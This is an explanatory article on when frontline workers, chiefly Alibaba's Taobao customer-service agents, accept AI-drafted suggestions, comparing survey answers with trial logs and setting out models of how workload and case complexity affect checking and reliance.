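# When workers follow AI suggestions: workload, case complexity and selective reliance

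## What does it mean to follow an AI suggestion, and how is it measured?

An AI assistant for frontline work is software that reads a case while a worker handles it and proposes what to do next. Customer-service agents see draft replies, and doctors see draft answers to patients' messages or estimates based on tissue images. The worker makes the final decision. An early field study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 customer-support agents and found that access to an assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average. This average combines cases in which agents used a suggestion with cases in which they ignored it. Workload and case difficulty may both affect whether a worker uses a suggestion, and that choice affects speed and errors.

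Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied one such assistant on Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, where agents handle refunds, exchanges and deliveries by text chat. In an invented example modelled on that system, a customer writes that she sent back a kettle nine days ago and has heard nothing since. A message box that only the agent can see displays a diagnosis, that the customer wants to know the status of her refund, and a proposed solution, to offer to press the seller to release the money. The agent can send this text with one click, copy it into the chat and edit it, or ignore it and type her own reply.

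Suppose the order record shows that this customer had asked for a replacement kettle, not a refund. The suggestion is wrong, and the agent will find out only if she opens the record. Checking means spending time to find out whether a suggestion is right before using it. It takes seconds each time, including in the many chats where the suggestion is fine. It is also hard to observe, because the Taobao message records show when an agent wrote to a customer but not when she looked up an order.

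### Counting acceptance, over-reliance and under-reliance

The acceptance rate, which some papers call adherence or usage, is the share of cases in which the worker uses the suggestion, edited or not. It varies a good deal with the definition of "use". Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, examined 919 replies that clinicians at a Dutch hospital sent to patients. The clinicians started from the AI draft in 58% of replies. Only 43% of those replies kept a tenth or more of the draft's wording, so on this stricter definition the clinicians used the suggestion in about a quarter of all replies. The stricter definition excludes cases where a clinician opened the draft by accident and deleted it, which the first definition counts as use.

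The measured rate also depends on how it is averaged. Ni and colleagues report that agents used a suggestion in 21.5% of chats, but the average of the agents' daily rates is 28.7%, because it gives a day with few chats the same weight as a day with many.

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong suggestion, such as sending a refund message to a customer who wanted a new kettle. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct suggestion and doing worse without it. Many different replies can be right in a chat, so an agent who ignores a correct suggestion but types an equally good answer has not under-relied on the assistant and has lost a little time at most. Both terms describe how a case turned out and do not imply carelessness, since a worker who sensibly follows an assistant that is usually right will sometimes accept a wrong suggestion.

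Researchers define over-reliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on the subject. In ten of them, researchers counted any acceptance of a wrong suggestion as over-reliance. In another ten, they excluded cases in which the person had already made the same mistake alone, because the suggestion had not changed the decision.

The narrower count requires a first answer from the worker before the suggestion appears. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, obtained one by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a gap of two weeks, with an AI estimate in view. They put the rate at which wrong AI advice overturned a correct first judgement at about 7%. Where answers are numbers, researchers can also measure partial influence with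 the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − first estimate)

A pathologist who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. This measure can't be calculated for the Taobao agents because they never committed to a reply before the suggestion appeared.

### Two kinds of selective reliance

A high acceptance rate can't be used to judge quality without knowing how often the suggestions are right. Suppose a worker accepts 90 suggestions out of 100. The worker has accepted at most five wrong suggestions if the assistant was right 95 times, but at least 30 if it was right only 60 times. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have not agreed on a proper acceptance rate, and they list several tests for excessive reliance. One is whether the acceptance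 rate exceeds the system's accuracy. This test is weak because a worker can accept fewer suggestions than are right and still accept many of the wrong ones. Another is whether the worker accepts wrong suggestions more often than right ones, which is closer to what an employer would want to know.

Selective reliance means using AI suggestions in some cases and not in others. The term covers two largely unrelated habits. In selection by situation, a worker's use of suggestions depends on circumstances, such as a long queue or a complex case. Selection by correctness means accepting right suggestions more often than wrong ones. The table describes four invented agents. Each handles 50 chats in quiet hours and 50 in busy hours, and the assistant is right in 80% of chats in both periods.

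| | No selection by correctness | Selection by correctness |
|---|---|---|
| **No selection by situation** | Ann accepts 50% of all suggestions, at all hours | Bo accepts 60% of right and 10% of wrong suggestions, at all hours |
| **Selection by situation** | Cem accepts 30% of all suggestions in quiet hours and 70% in busy hours | Dee accepts 45% of right and 5% of wrong suggestions in quiet hours, 75% and 15% in busy hours |

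All four accept half of the suggestions, so a manager who saw only the acceptance rate could not tell them apart. But Ann and Cem each accept ten wrong suggestions per 100 chats, while Bo and Dee accept two each. Cem could truthfully say in a survey that he uses the assistant selectively, even though the way he chooses suggestions does not filter out the wrong ones.

This changes if the assistant's accuracy varies with the situation. If it is right in 90% of quiet chats and 70% of busy ones, Cem accepts 12 wrong suggestions and Ann still accepts ten. If the two accuracies are swapped, Cem accepts only eight, and in the totals he seems to favour right suggestions even though he never judged whether any were right. A study that pools quiet and busy hours can therefore confuse accepting suggestions based on workload with judging them on their merits.

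Acceptance has to be measured separately for good and bad suggestions, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also points out, before anyone can say whether reliance was appropriate. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give the distinction a mathematical form. They define a person's reliance level as

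γ = Pr[a = y(AI) | y(AI) ≠ y(H)]

where a is the final decision, y(AI) the AI's recommendation and y(H) the person's own. In words, γ is the probability of going with the AI when the two disagree. Cases of agreement drop out, because there one cannot tell whom the person followed.

Guo and colleagues then imagine an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI as often as the real person does, but always in the cases where the AI has the greatest expected advantage. The "discrimination loss" is the payoff the real person loses, compared with this ideal, by choosing worse cases in which to follow the AI. The ideal decision-maker may still lose some payoff because the rate of following the AI is too high or too low, and this is the "reliance loss". Two people with the same γ can have very different discrimination losses.

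### What counts as workload, and what counts as complexity

Workload is the amount of work waiting or in hand. Studies measure it in several ways that need not rise and fall together:

- A queue is work that waits. In the busy version of an experiment by Snyder, Keppler and Leider, in *Algorithm Reliance, Fast and Slow*, participants recommended jokes to simulated customers who arrived every eight seconds on average and stood in a visible line. Pay depended on the customer's rating of the joke and on the total time, waiting included.
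- Concurrency is the number of cases a worker handles at the same moment. The Taobao agents averaged 2.68 chats.
- Volume is the total over a day or a year. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, counted the patients and visits per year of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York.
- Time pressure is a deadline or a reward for speed on each decision. Rosbach and colleagues imposed a time limit on half of their images.
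- The number of prompts is how many suggestions, warnings or reminders the software puts in front of the worker per case.

Workload can be high by one measure and low by another. An agent can face a long queue with only one chat open, and a clinician can see thousands of patients a year and still have time for each. Some designs also combine two kinds of workload. The joke experiment has both a queue and a reward for speed, so its results cannot separate their effects. *Algorithm Reliance* treats whether a worker follows the advice and how quickly she does so as separate decisions, so there are two things to observe even within one kind of workload.

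Mental workload is the effort a task demands of a person. Researchers commonly measure it with a questionnaire after the task. Two agents with identical queues may report quite different mental workloads.

Case complexity is how much information and how many steps a case needs, including reading the customer's or patient's history, though there is no single accepted definition. Figliè and colleagues use Wood's 1986 scheme, which has three components. Component complexity concerns the number of steps and, according to *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024), the number of separate sources to consult. Coordinative complexity concerns how far the steps depend on one another. For example, an agent cannot promise a new kettle until the seller confirms the stock. Dynamic complexity arises when things change midway, such as when the customer decides she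 wants a refund after all.

A case with few steps can still be very uncertain. Estimating the share of tumour cells in one image is a single judgement, but experts may well disagree on the answer. A dispute with six earlier contacts can take a long time to read but be clear once the agent has read it. An assistant that summarises the record would help a great deal with the dispute and hardly at all with the image.

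Labels also vary between papers. Ancker and colleagues classed the number of alerts per visit as a measure of complexity, reasoning that patients with more conditions trigger more alerts. Another researcher could as easily call it workload. Ancker and colleagues state that no validated measures of either concept exist for health-record data, so they constructed their own. A finding about "workload" or "complexity" is therefore of little use to a reader who doesn't know what the study counted.

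### What surveys, logs and experiments can show

Surveys rely on memory, which is a poor guide to rates. An agent who handles most of her chats at peak hours will remember most of her acceptances from those hours, even if she accepted suggestions at the same rate all day. People can also misjudge how much they use AI. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 people's own accounts with their chat histories, some 140,000 prompts, and found that they under-reported how often they asked AI for judgements and decisions on personal questions. The gap could be smaller for work tasks, because people may be shyer about personal questions. Alibaba's survey of its agents cannot show whether it is, because the survey was anonymous and an agent's answers cannot be matched to her log.

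Logs record what workers did but not why. If agents accept suggestions less often when they have more chats open, they may be too busy to read them. But skilled agents, who need the assistant less, may also take on more chats, or busy hours may bring different problems. Taobao's system uses agents' past performance when it assigns customers, so different agents may well get different cases. Statistical controls can adjust for some of these differences, but only the recorded ones.

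Logs miss some of the influence that suggestions have. An agent who reads the diagnosis, finds it useful and types her own reply is recorded as a non-user. Logs also seldom show whether a suggestion was right, so Ni and colleagues had to estimate this by checking whether the suggestion's topic matched the category that the agent recorded at the end of the chat.

Counting accepted suggestions works even less well when people go back and forth with an AI tool over a long task. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) propose instead estimating the fraction of work steps that the tool saved. They gave 40 software developers either one hour or four hours for a programming task. The score was clearly higher in the one-hour group, at 0.45 against 0.31. The share of AI-written code that developers kept was also higher in that group, at 15% against 5%, but with 20 people in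 each group this difference was not statistically significant. The older measure may be noisier. The validation also assumes that a tight deadline raises reliance, so the study is better evidence about measurement than about deadlines.

Experiments can show what causes people to accept AI suggestions within a set task. If participants are randomly assigned to face a long line of customers or not, a difference in acceptance between the groups is due to the line. But experiments are less realistic than everyday work. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. The experimenter also usually decides how often the AI errs, which determines in advance how risky it is to accept its suggestions without checking.

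A field experiment uses random assignment in a real workplace. Alibaba randomly chose 2,895 of 5,940 new agents to receive its assistant. Comparing the two groups gives the effect of access, the average effect of having the tool whether or not agents use it. The effect of use is the effect among workers who use the tool because they have access to it. If access shortens chats by two seconds on average and agents use suggestions in a quarter of chats, use shortens those chats by about eight seconds, assuming the assistant has no effect on chats in which agents don't use its suggestions. Alibaba did not randomise the number of open chats or the difficulty of the cases, so the experiment's only evidence on when agents accept suggestions comes from logs and a survey.

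## When do customer-service agents say they follow suggestions, and what do their logs show?

Taobao's agents are gig workers who answer customers remotely, taking over when a customer with a complaint asks the chatbot for a person. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe how Alibaba pays them in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, a study of a later AI system on the same platform. Basic pay is proportional to the number of chats an agent completes in a shift, multiplied by a coefficient for service quality. When many customers are waiting, an agent who saves time can therefore complete more chats and earn more. Most agents told Alibaba that they followed the assistant during busy periods, but the logs from the company's trial show that they followed it slightly less often then.

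### The assistant and the trial

Alibaba built the assistant in 2023 on its own Qwen language models and trained it on past chats, order details and customer information. The assistant writes two lines of text addressed to the customer, one for the diagnosis and one for the proposed solution. Both appear at the start of the chat, so they mainly help the agent open the conversation.

The diagnosis can also save the agent some reading. According to *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, a Tuck School of Business article from the university of one of the researchers, the assistant analysed the customer's earlier conversations and the order data and gave the agent a quick synopsis of the problem. An agent facing a long dispute could use that synopsis even if she wrote the whole reply herself.

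The trial covered 5,940 agents, about 16% of the official agents who handle complaints for the whole platform. All had been in the job for less than a year, with an average of about four months. Alibaba used their ID numbers to randomly select about half of them to receive the assistant. The trial ran from 23 January to 19 February 2024. In the four weeks before it, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the 24 measures that Ni and colleagues compared, including chat length, customer ratings and the number of open chats. The day after the trial ended, Alibaba gave the assistant to every agent.

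Agents with the assistant handled 543,651 chats during the trial, or about 19 per agent per working day over about ten working days each. The logs therefore come from agents who were new to the tool and fairly new to the job.

### What the agents said

Five months after the trial, Alibaba invited agents to fill in an anonymous questionnaire on its internal messaging platform and received 834 valid responses. When asked how often they followed the assistant's suggestions, 47.1% of respondents chose "sometimes", 41.6% "often", 6.7% "never" and 4.6% "always". Ni and colleagues consider this broadly in line with the trial logs. This is hard to judge because "often" could describe an agent who accepts a third of all suggestions or one who accepts most of them.

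Another question asked under what conditions agents tended to follow the assistant, and offered four answers:

- during peak hours or periods of high workload: 66.9%
- when handling complex cases that require a review of the customer's history: 52.4%
- when dealing with simple cases: 28.2%
- when workload is relatively light: 8.8%

The shares add up to 156%, so agents could evidently choose more than one answer. Taken at face value, the answers show that agents follow suggestions depending on the situation, and they chose high workload more than seven times as often as light workload. None of the four answers was about whether the suggestion was correct, so an agent who follows suggestions whenever they look right, regardless of the situation, had no answer that fit.

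The shares are also percentages of agents rather than chats, so they show when agents say they follow suggestions more often, but not how much more often. An agent who accepts 12% of suggestions at peak hours and 10% at other times could truthfully choose the first answer, and so could one who accepts 80% at peak hours and 10% at other times.

Agents' other answers are consistent with this. Of the seven detailed benefits Alibaba asked about, agents rated faster replies highest on average, followed by help in understanding the customer's case. Faster replies are useful in a busy hour, and help with understanding is useful when a case has a long history.

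### What the logs show

Agents used a suggestion in 21.5% of chats overall. In about four in five of those chats (17.1% of all chats), they sent it unedited, and in the rest (4.4%) they edited it first. Use varied widely among agents. Ni and colleagues report that 17.9% of those with access never used a suggestion during the trial, while 6.2% used one in every chat.

Ni and colleagues ran two kinds of analysis to see what goes with higher or lower use of the assistant. The first gave each agent and each date its own baseline, so it compared an agent's chats with her other chats, after adjusting for days when everyone used the assistant more or less than usual. The second compared agents with one another, using what was known about each agent before the trial. The table gives the estimates.

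| Comparison | Difference in use, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| **Between chats of the same agent** | |
| Each extra chat open when the new chat starts | −0.6 |
| A customer's first contact, compared with a repeat contact | +0.8 |
| A refund, shipping-fee, exchange, reshipment or repair issue, compared with any other issue | +1.4 to +2.3 |
| **Between agents** | |
| Each extra open chat in the agent's average before the trial | −10.7 |
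| Each extra point in the agent's average customer rating before the trial (on a scale of 1 to 5) | −3.5 |
| Twice as long in the job | −2.9 |

If an agent goes from two open chats to five, the estimate implies that her use of suggestions falls by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 percentage points (between about 1.2 and 2.4, allowing for statistical error), or 18 fewer accepted suggestions per 1,000 chats. If use is 21.5% at the average of 2.68 open chats, it falls from about 21.9% with two chats open to 20.1% with five. Five open chats is more than two standard deviations above the average, so the number of open chats hardly matters over most of the range that occurs in practice.

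The survey would lead us to expect a quite different result. If, for example, two-thirds of agents accepted 30% of suggestions when busy and 15% when not, and the rest did not vary, the average acceptance rate would be ten points higher in busy periods. This difference would be easy to see in half a million chats if the number of open chats were a good measure of busy periods.

A single slope can hide a change in direction, however. Agents might use suggestions less as they go from two chats to four and then much more at six, when they are desperate, and the estimate would still be a slight decline because so few chats start with six others open. Ni and colleagues do not report the rate of use at each number of open chats, although their data would allow it.

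Daily volume, another measure of workload, shows the same pattern. The average daily rate of use is 28.7%, but the overall rate is 21.5%, which means use tends to be lower on days when an agent handles many chats. This may be because some agents handle many chats every day and seldom use the assistant, so the gap doesn't establish that individual agents use it less on their busy days.

The logs contain no direct measure of case complexity. The closest proxy for a case "requiring customer history review" is a repeat contact, since a customer who has written before has a history to read. If agents turned to the assistant for such cases, use should be higher on repeat contacts, but it is 0.8 points lower. This is weak evidence against the survey, because repeat contacts are not always more complex than first contacts. A customer may simply be asking for the third time where her refund is. The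 suggestions may also suit repeat contacts less well, because the customer may have already tried the obvious remedy.

Use varies far more between agents than between situations. Ni and colleagues sorted the agents into fifths by their average customer rating before the trial. Use was 39.3% in the lowest-rated fifth, then 25.3%, 21.9% and 18.0%, and 18.3% in the highest-rated fifth. Two-thirds of the drop is between the lowest fifth and the next. The type of problem does not explain the gap between the top and bottom fifths, which is about 16 points after statistical adjustment both in all chats and in shipping-fee chats alone.

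Top-ranked agents used the assistant less in the logs, and fewer of them called it helpful in the survey. Of the respondents in the two lowest performance ranks, 71.2% agreed that the suggestions were helpful to their work, compared with 62.4% in the top rank. These groups had 191 and 93 people, so the difference could be due to chance. But about half of the 35 top-ranked agents who wrote a comment raised concerns about accuracy, which is one plausible reason for their lower use. The survey and the logs disagree mainly about when agents use suggestions.

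Agents who had averaged one more open chat before the trial used suggestions 10.7 points less, about 18 times the difference that one more open chat makes for the same agent. The gap between agents is more likely to arise because those who can manage more chats at once need less help, so comparing only different agents could exaggerate how much workload discourages use. The gap remains after adjustment for ratings, time in the job and chat length, so it may reflect abilities that these measures miss, such as fast typing or a good stock of ready-made replies.

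Even the comparison within agents shows only an association, because Alibaba randomised only access to the assistant. Suggestions may help an agent finish chats sooner, which would leave her with fewer open chats in the hours when she uses them most. This probably explains little of the association, at least for the highest-rated fifth of agents, because access to the assistant made no significant difference to how many chats they had open. Customers may also differ at busy times. The analysis adjusts for the type of issue and whether the customer had written before, but not for how angry the customer was or how long she had waited.

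### Why the answers and the logs might disagree

The number of chats an agent has open is a poor measure of whether it is a peak hour. *Asymmetries of Service* (2024) describes models of chat centres in which each agent serves a limited number of customers at once while others wait in a queue. If Taobao works in a similar way, an agent may have three chats open both in mid-afternoon, when nobody is waiting, and at the evening peak, when hundreds are. She may well feel the difference, because in the evening a new customer arrives as soon as she finishes with one.

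The baselines in the within-agent analysis add to the problem. If every agent relied more on the assistant on the day of a big sale, the analysis would attribute the increase to the date and none of it to workload. It has no corresponding baseline for the hour of the day, and no measure of the queue. The estimate of −0.6 points therefore compares only chats that the same agent started on the same day, according to how many others she had open. It shows no increase in the use of suggestions when more chats were open, but use could still be higher at peak hours.

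Ni and colleagues could use the trial data to test this explanation, which is the most obvious way to reconcile the survey with the logs, but they do not report such a test. Each chat has a start time, and they have already repeated their main analyses of speed and quality hour by hour. They could also calculate the hourly share of chats in which agents used a suggestion and compare it with the number of customers who arrived. If agents described their habits correctly, each agent should use suggestions in a larger share of chats when more customers arrive.

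The survey respondents may differ from the agents in the trial. Ni and colleagues say they surveyed agents who had the assistant in the trial, but 19.1% of respondents said they had worked for more than two years. Everyone in the trial had been in the job for less than a year when it began, so none of them could have served for much more than 17 months by the time of the survey, five months after the trial ended. Either some respondents counted earlier experience elsewhere, or about 159 of the 834 were never in the trial.

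These 159 long-serving agents cannot account for the mismatch on their own. Even if all of them chose peak hours, so did 399 of the other 675 respondents (59%). Similarly, if all of them chose complex cases and none chose simple ones, complex cases would still be the more common answer among the other respondents, at 41% compared with at most 35% for simple cases.

Agents who did not respond are a bigger unknown. The remaining 675 respondents are at most 23% of the agents who had the assistant in the trial, and people who like a tool may be more willing to answer questions about it. This may be why only 6.7% of respondents said they never use suggestions, compared with 17.9% of agents in the trial logs, although some non-users may have started using the assistant by the time of the survey. Alibaba asked respondents how long they had worked, so it could at least compare the answers of newer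 and longer-serving agents.

Agents' use of the assistant could also have changed a lot in five months. Use rose steadily during the four-week trial, and the whole increase came from suggestions that agents sent unedited, while the share they edited stayed about the same. Sending a message with one click would suit a busy hour. Agents who had worked with the assistant for about ten days may not yet have formed the habits they described in the summer.

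Their workload may have grown as well. The 647 agents whom Wang and colleagues studied in August 2024 had an average of 3.14 chats open and handled more than 1,000 chats each that month, whereas the agents with the assistant in the winter trial handled fewer than 200 each in four weeks. Alibaba chose the August group at random from its customer-service workers, who had more experience on average than the trial's newcomers. When the August agents refer to "peak hours", they may mean a kind of pressure that the newcomers seldom faced.

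The software around the assistant was changing too. In May 2024 Alibaba developed an AI agent that writes to customers itself while a human supervises. It probably had little influence on the survey answers, because it could take on fewer than 10% of chats and Alibaba did not extend it to all agents until September. The trial data can test only part of this explanation. Ni and colleagues could check whether the link between open chats and use shifted from the first week to the fourth, but any change after 19 February would appear only in later logs.

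Another possible explanation is that agents misremember how often they follow suggestions. Some support comes from Cheng and colleagues, whose participants under-reported how often they asked AI for personal judgements and often expressed surprise when they saw an analysis of their own chat histories. *Objective Smartphone Screen Time Monitoring Among Caregivers of Preschool-Aged Children* cites a meta-analysis in which self-reported digital media use correlated only moderately with logged use, and points out that short, repeated actions during other activities may be especially hard to report. Accepting a suggestion is this kind of action, since it takes only a click and an agent may do it several times a day.

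*Evolving with AI* (2026) found a similar gap among software developers. The amounts of text typed and deleted grew much faster among AI users than among non-users, but developers described the change in more reserved terms when surveyed. These comparisons mostly concern how much people do, while the Alibaba question was about the conditions in which they do it. The comparisons make faulty recall a plausible explanation for the Alibaba answers, but they don't show that it is the correct one.

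Agents' answers could reflect either of two kinds of faulty recall. If agents remember how many suggestions they accepted, the number of chats at peak hours could explain their answers about workload. It would not explain their answers about complexity if simple cases are more common, as seems likely, because agents would then remember more acceptances in simple cases. If agents instead remember the occasions when help mattered most, both peak hours and complex cases would stand out. A suggestion that helped an agent with four impatient customers is more memorable than ten that each saved her a few seconds. Researchers cannot test either explanation with an anonymous survey that agents filled in months later. They would need answers they can match to logs, ideally from agents who are asked about a chat soon after it ends.

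Agents and researchers may also mean different things by "follow". An agent who reads the assistant's diagnosis, agrees and types her own reply may feel she has followed the assistant, although researchers using the logs would count her as a non-user. This difference would matter most in complex cases, where an agent might find the summary of the customer's history useful but the proposed message too general to send.

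Ni and colleagues found no significant change in the speed or quality of work among agents who had the assistant but never sent any of its suggestions. This is evidence against a large hidden influence from reading the diagnoses, since these agents should have improved if reading them had helped much. But agents who never send a suggestion may not read the diagnoses either. The result also doesn't show what happens among agents who use the assistant in some chats, who are the most likely to read a diagnosis in a long dispute and then write the reply themselves.

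## Why would a busy worker accept more suggestions, or fewer?

A suggestion can save an agent the time it takes to read a record and type a reply, but the suggestion itself takes time to read and longer to check. In a simple model of this choice, a sensible worker may accept either more suggestions or fewer in a busy hour, depending on the case.

### The cost of checking

Suppose an agent has three options in each case. She can work alone and ignore the suggestion, accept it unchecked, or check it first and correct it if she finds a mistake. She chooses the option with the lowest cost:

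cost = w × seconds + 600 × chance of error

Here w is the value of one second of her time, and it rises with workload. A saved second is worth little when nobody is waiting, but when there is a queue, it lets her start the next paid chat sooner and shortens the wait for everyone else in line. If w is 1 in a quiet hour, an error is as bad as losing 600 seconds, or ten minutes, of quiet time.

The table works through two invented cases, one simple and one complex.

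| Case and option | Seconds | Chance of error | Cost at w = 1 | Cost at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, alone | 8 | 2% | **20** | **28** |
| Simple, accepted unchecked | 10 | 5% | 40 | 50 |
| Simple, checked first | 25 | 2% | 37 | 62 |
| Complex, alone | 300 | 15% | 390 | 690 |
| Complex, accepted unchecked | 10 | 30% | 190 | **200** |
| Complex, checked first | 120 | 10% | **180** | 300 |

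In the simple case, a customer asks how long refunds take, and the agent has a stock reply ready. Pasting it is quicker than reading the AI's suggestion and at least as accurate as the other options, so she answers without the AI however busy she is.

The complex case is a dispute with six earlier contacts. If the agent works alone, she reads for five minutes and may still miss something. With the suggestion, she knows which facts matter, and looking up only those is faster and more accurate than working alone. In a quiet hour she checks them, because checking costs 180 and accepting the suggestion unchecked costs 190. When w doubles, checking costs 300 and accepting unchecked costs 200, so she stops checking and her error rate in such cases rises from 10% to 30%.

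The switch comes where the two costs are equal:

120w + 60 = 10w + 180, so w = 120 ÷ 110 ≈ 1.09

Checking takes 110 extra seconds per case and prevents 20 errors per 100 cases. If each error is a loss of 600, checking saves 0.2 × 600 = 120 per case, so it is worthwhile only while those 110 seconds are worth less than 120. The two options start out nearly equal, so a rise of about 9% in the value of time (w) is enough to make the agent stop checking. If each error were a loss of 1,200, the agent would switch at about w = 2.18 and would still check at w = 2.

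### Why acceptance can go either way

Each second an option takes counts against it with weight w, so slow options become less attractive as workload rises. A worker who changes her choice under pressure therefore always moves to a faster option. Pressure never lowers the error rate on a given case, because an option that was both faster and more accurate would have been the better choice in the quiet hour too. Its effect on acceptance depends on whether the fastest option is the unchecked suggestion or the worker's own reply.

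In a third invented case, a question about a coupon, acceptance falls as w rises from 1 to 2. The agent's stock reply takes 4 seconds and is wrong 12% of the time. The suggestion takes 10 seconds to read and send and has the same error rate. Checking it takes 30 seconds and reduces the error rate to 4%. At w = 1, the costs are 76 for the stock reply, 82 for the unchecked suggestion and 54 for the checked one, so she checks the suggestion. At w = 2, they are 80, 92 and 84, so she sends the stock reply.

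Her error rate triples here too, from 4% to 12%, but this time she has stopped using the assistant. A manager who watched only the acceptance rate would see it rise for disputes and fall for coupon questions, even though her work had become worse on both.

Even where pressure leads workers to accept more suggestions, the logged acceptance rate may barely change. Suppose 30 of 100 suggestions in complex disputes are wrong, and an agent who checks finds 20 of those. If she discards the 20 and writes her own replies, her acceptance rate is 80%, and it rises to 100% when she stops checking. If she edits the 20 instead, the log still counts them as accepted, so her rate stays at 100% when she stops checking, though the log would show fewer edits.

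This suggests one way to reconcile what the Alibaba agents said with their logs, though the explanation is untested and the numbers here are invented. Suppose a tenth of chats are complex, and agents stop checking suggestions in those chats when they are busy. If acceptance rises by 20 points in those chats, it rises by 2 points overall. If busy agents also replace suggestions with stock replies in 3% of the other chats, acceptance falls by 2.7 points overall. Together, these changes lower acceptance slightly, as in the logs, but agents thinking of their complex chats could still truthfully say that they follow the assistant at peak hours.

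On this reading, when workers have an extra chat open, they should use suggestions more often in complex cases and less often in simple ones. Ni and colleagues could check for this difference by making separate estimates for first and repeat contacts. Workers use suggestions slightly less on repeat contacts, which is weak evidence against this reading.

### How a queue makes checking more expensive

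The simple model does not explain how a queue changes the value of time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive it from the delay that each minute of checking causes for everyone else. In their model, tasks arrive at random and wait for a team that handles them one at a time. An AI tool drafts an answer, and a reviewer glances at the draft and estimates the chance π that it contains an error. Review removes errors quickly at first and then more slowly. The reviewer should check a draft only if its risk is above a threshold:

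π* = θ ÷ (κK)

where θ is the cost of a unit of the reviewer's time, κ is her skill at finding errors and K is the cost of an error that escapes. A longer queue raises θ because more tasks wait while she checks. The threshold then rises and more drafts go out unread. For drafts above the threshold, the best review time is

r = (1 ÷ κ) × log(κKπ ÷ θ)

so she also spends less time on the drafts she does check.

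Bartolucci and Vivo compare two workflows in which tasks arrive equally often but risky drafts are more common in one. The threshold is 10.6% in the safer workflow and 32.9% in the riskier one. For a draft with a 50% chance of error, the formula gives a review time of about 0.77 units in the safer workflow and 0.21 in the riskier one. In each case, review reduces the chance of error to the threshold. The reviewer, who is unbiased and reasons correctly, checks less where the drafts are worse because missed errors come back to the same team as correction work and lengthen the queue.

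In this part of the model, every task goes through the AI tool. The reviewer has no stock reply to use instead of the suggestion, so pressure can only make her check less.

Bartolucci and Vivo also hold the cost of an escaped error constant, although correcting an error takes time, and time is worth more in a busy period. In the simple model, suppose the agent must later spend 300 seconds repairing each error, on top of the 600. Checking the complex case then costs 150w + 60 and accepting it unchecked costs 100w + 180, so she keeps checking until w reaches 2.4 instead of 1.09. An agent therefore has much more reason to keep checking under pressure if she must fix her own mistakes than if a colleague fixes them.

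In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) give the decision to a system manager instead of the worker. Each task arrives with a risk score. The manager lets the AI decide tasks below a risk threshold and sends the rest to a queue of human experts. Wang and Rachev prove that the best threshold rises with the backlog, so the AI decides more of the risky tasks when the experts are busy. The manager gives up some accuracy to keep waiting times down, much as the hurried agent does.

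But Wang and Rachev's threshold falls when the AI becomes less reliable, while Bartolucci and Vivo's rises when risky drafts become more common. These results are compatible because the comparisons differ. Wang and Rachev compare a reliable and an unreliable AI at the same backlog, and they set the threshold on the AI's risk score, which understates the true risk once reliability falls. Bartolucci and Vivo let the backlog grow as the drafts get worse. Wang and Rachev's manager also knows when the AI has become less reliable, but a customer-service agent may take weeks to notice.

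### When a suggestion makes a hurried worker think harder

In the models so far, a busy worker puts less thought into each suggestion. Boyaci, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and machine*, find that a machine's input can instead increase people's mental effort when they are under the most strain, for instance from time pressure or multitasking. Their model uses rational inattention, a theory in which thinking takes effort and people choose how much of it to do before deciding. The machine supplies accurate but sometimes incomplete information, which people can take in without effort. In the model, this information always improves the overall accuracy of decisions, but it can make certain kinds of error, such as false alarms, more common.

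For example, an agent who knows that most complaints concern late refunds may be too rushed to open any records, so she sends everyone the refund message. If the assistant then correctly tells her that one customer has already received a refund, the usual message no longer fits, and it becomes worth her time to open that customer's record and work out the problem herself.

This depends on the assumption that the information is accurate. The worker in *Human and Machine* has no reason to check what the machine provides, so she puts her extra effort into finding out the rest. The agent in the simple model receives a complete answer that may be wrong, and accepting it saves her effort. Alibaba's assistant provides both a diagnosis, which is partial information but can be wrong, and a proposed solution, which is a complete answer. If the models are a fair guide, pressure could make agents rely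 more on the solution while the diagnosis prompts some of them to look further.

### Delegation, and why better AI can mean less checking

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies a choice very close to the one in the simple model. A worker either does a task manually or delegates it to an AI system and decides how much effort to put into verification. When she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. Each extra unit of verification is more burdensome than the last and finds fewer errors. The worker maximises her own payoff, but her employer gains more from success and loses more from failure than she does.

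Huang and colleagues prove that the best choice is always one of three: manual work, delegation without checks, or delegation with checks. A small change in a worker's speed or checking skill can move her abruptly from one to another, just as the agent in the simple model checks every complex case at w = 1.08 and none at w = 1.10. When they add a cost that grows with the amount of delegation, the transition becomes gradual. Real workers probably also change more gradually, because the switching point differs from case to case.

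In Huang and colleagues' model, a better AI system can also lead to worse work. In their numerical illustration, the worker succeeds in 75% of tasks and the AI in 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. If she is poor at finding AI errors and the effort of doing a task manually lowers her payoff by 1, manual work gives her 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 3.5. Delegating without checking gives her 3.1, so she does the task herself. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating gives her 3.8, so she switches, and her success rate drops from 75% to 70%. With the employer's payoffs from the same illustration, her value to the employer falls from 7.2 to 6.2, below the 6.4 that Huang and colleagues use as the standard for a qualified worker.

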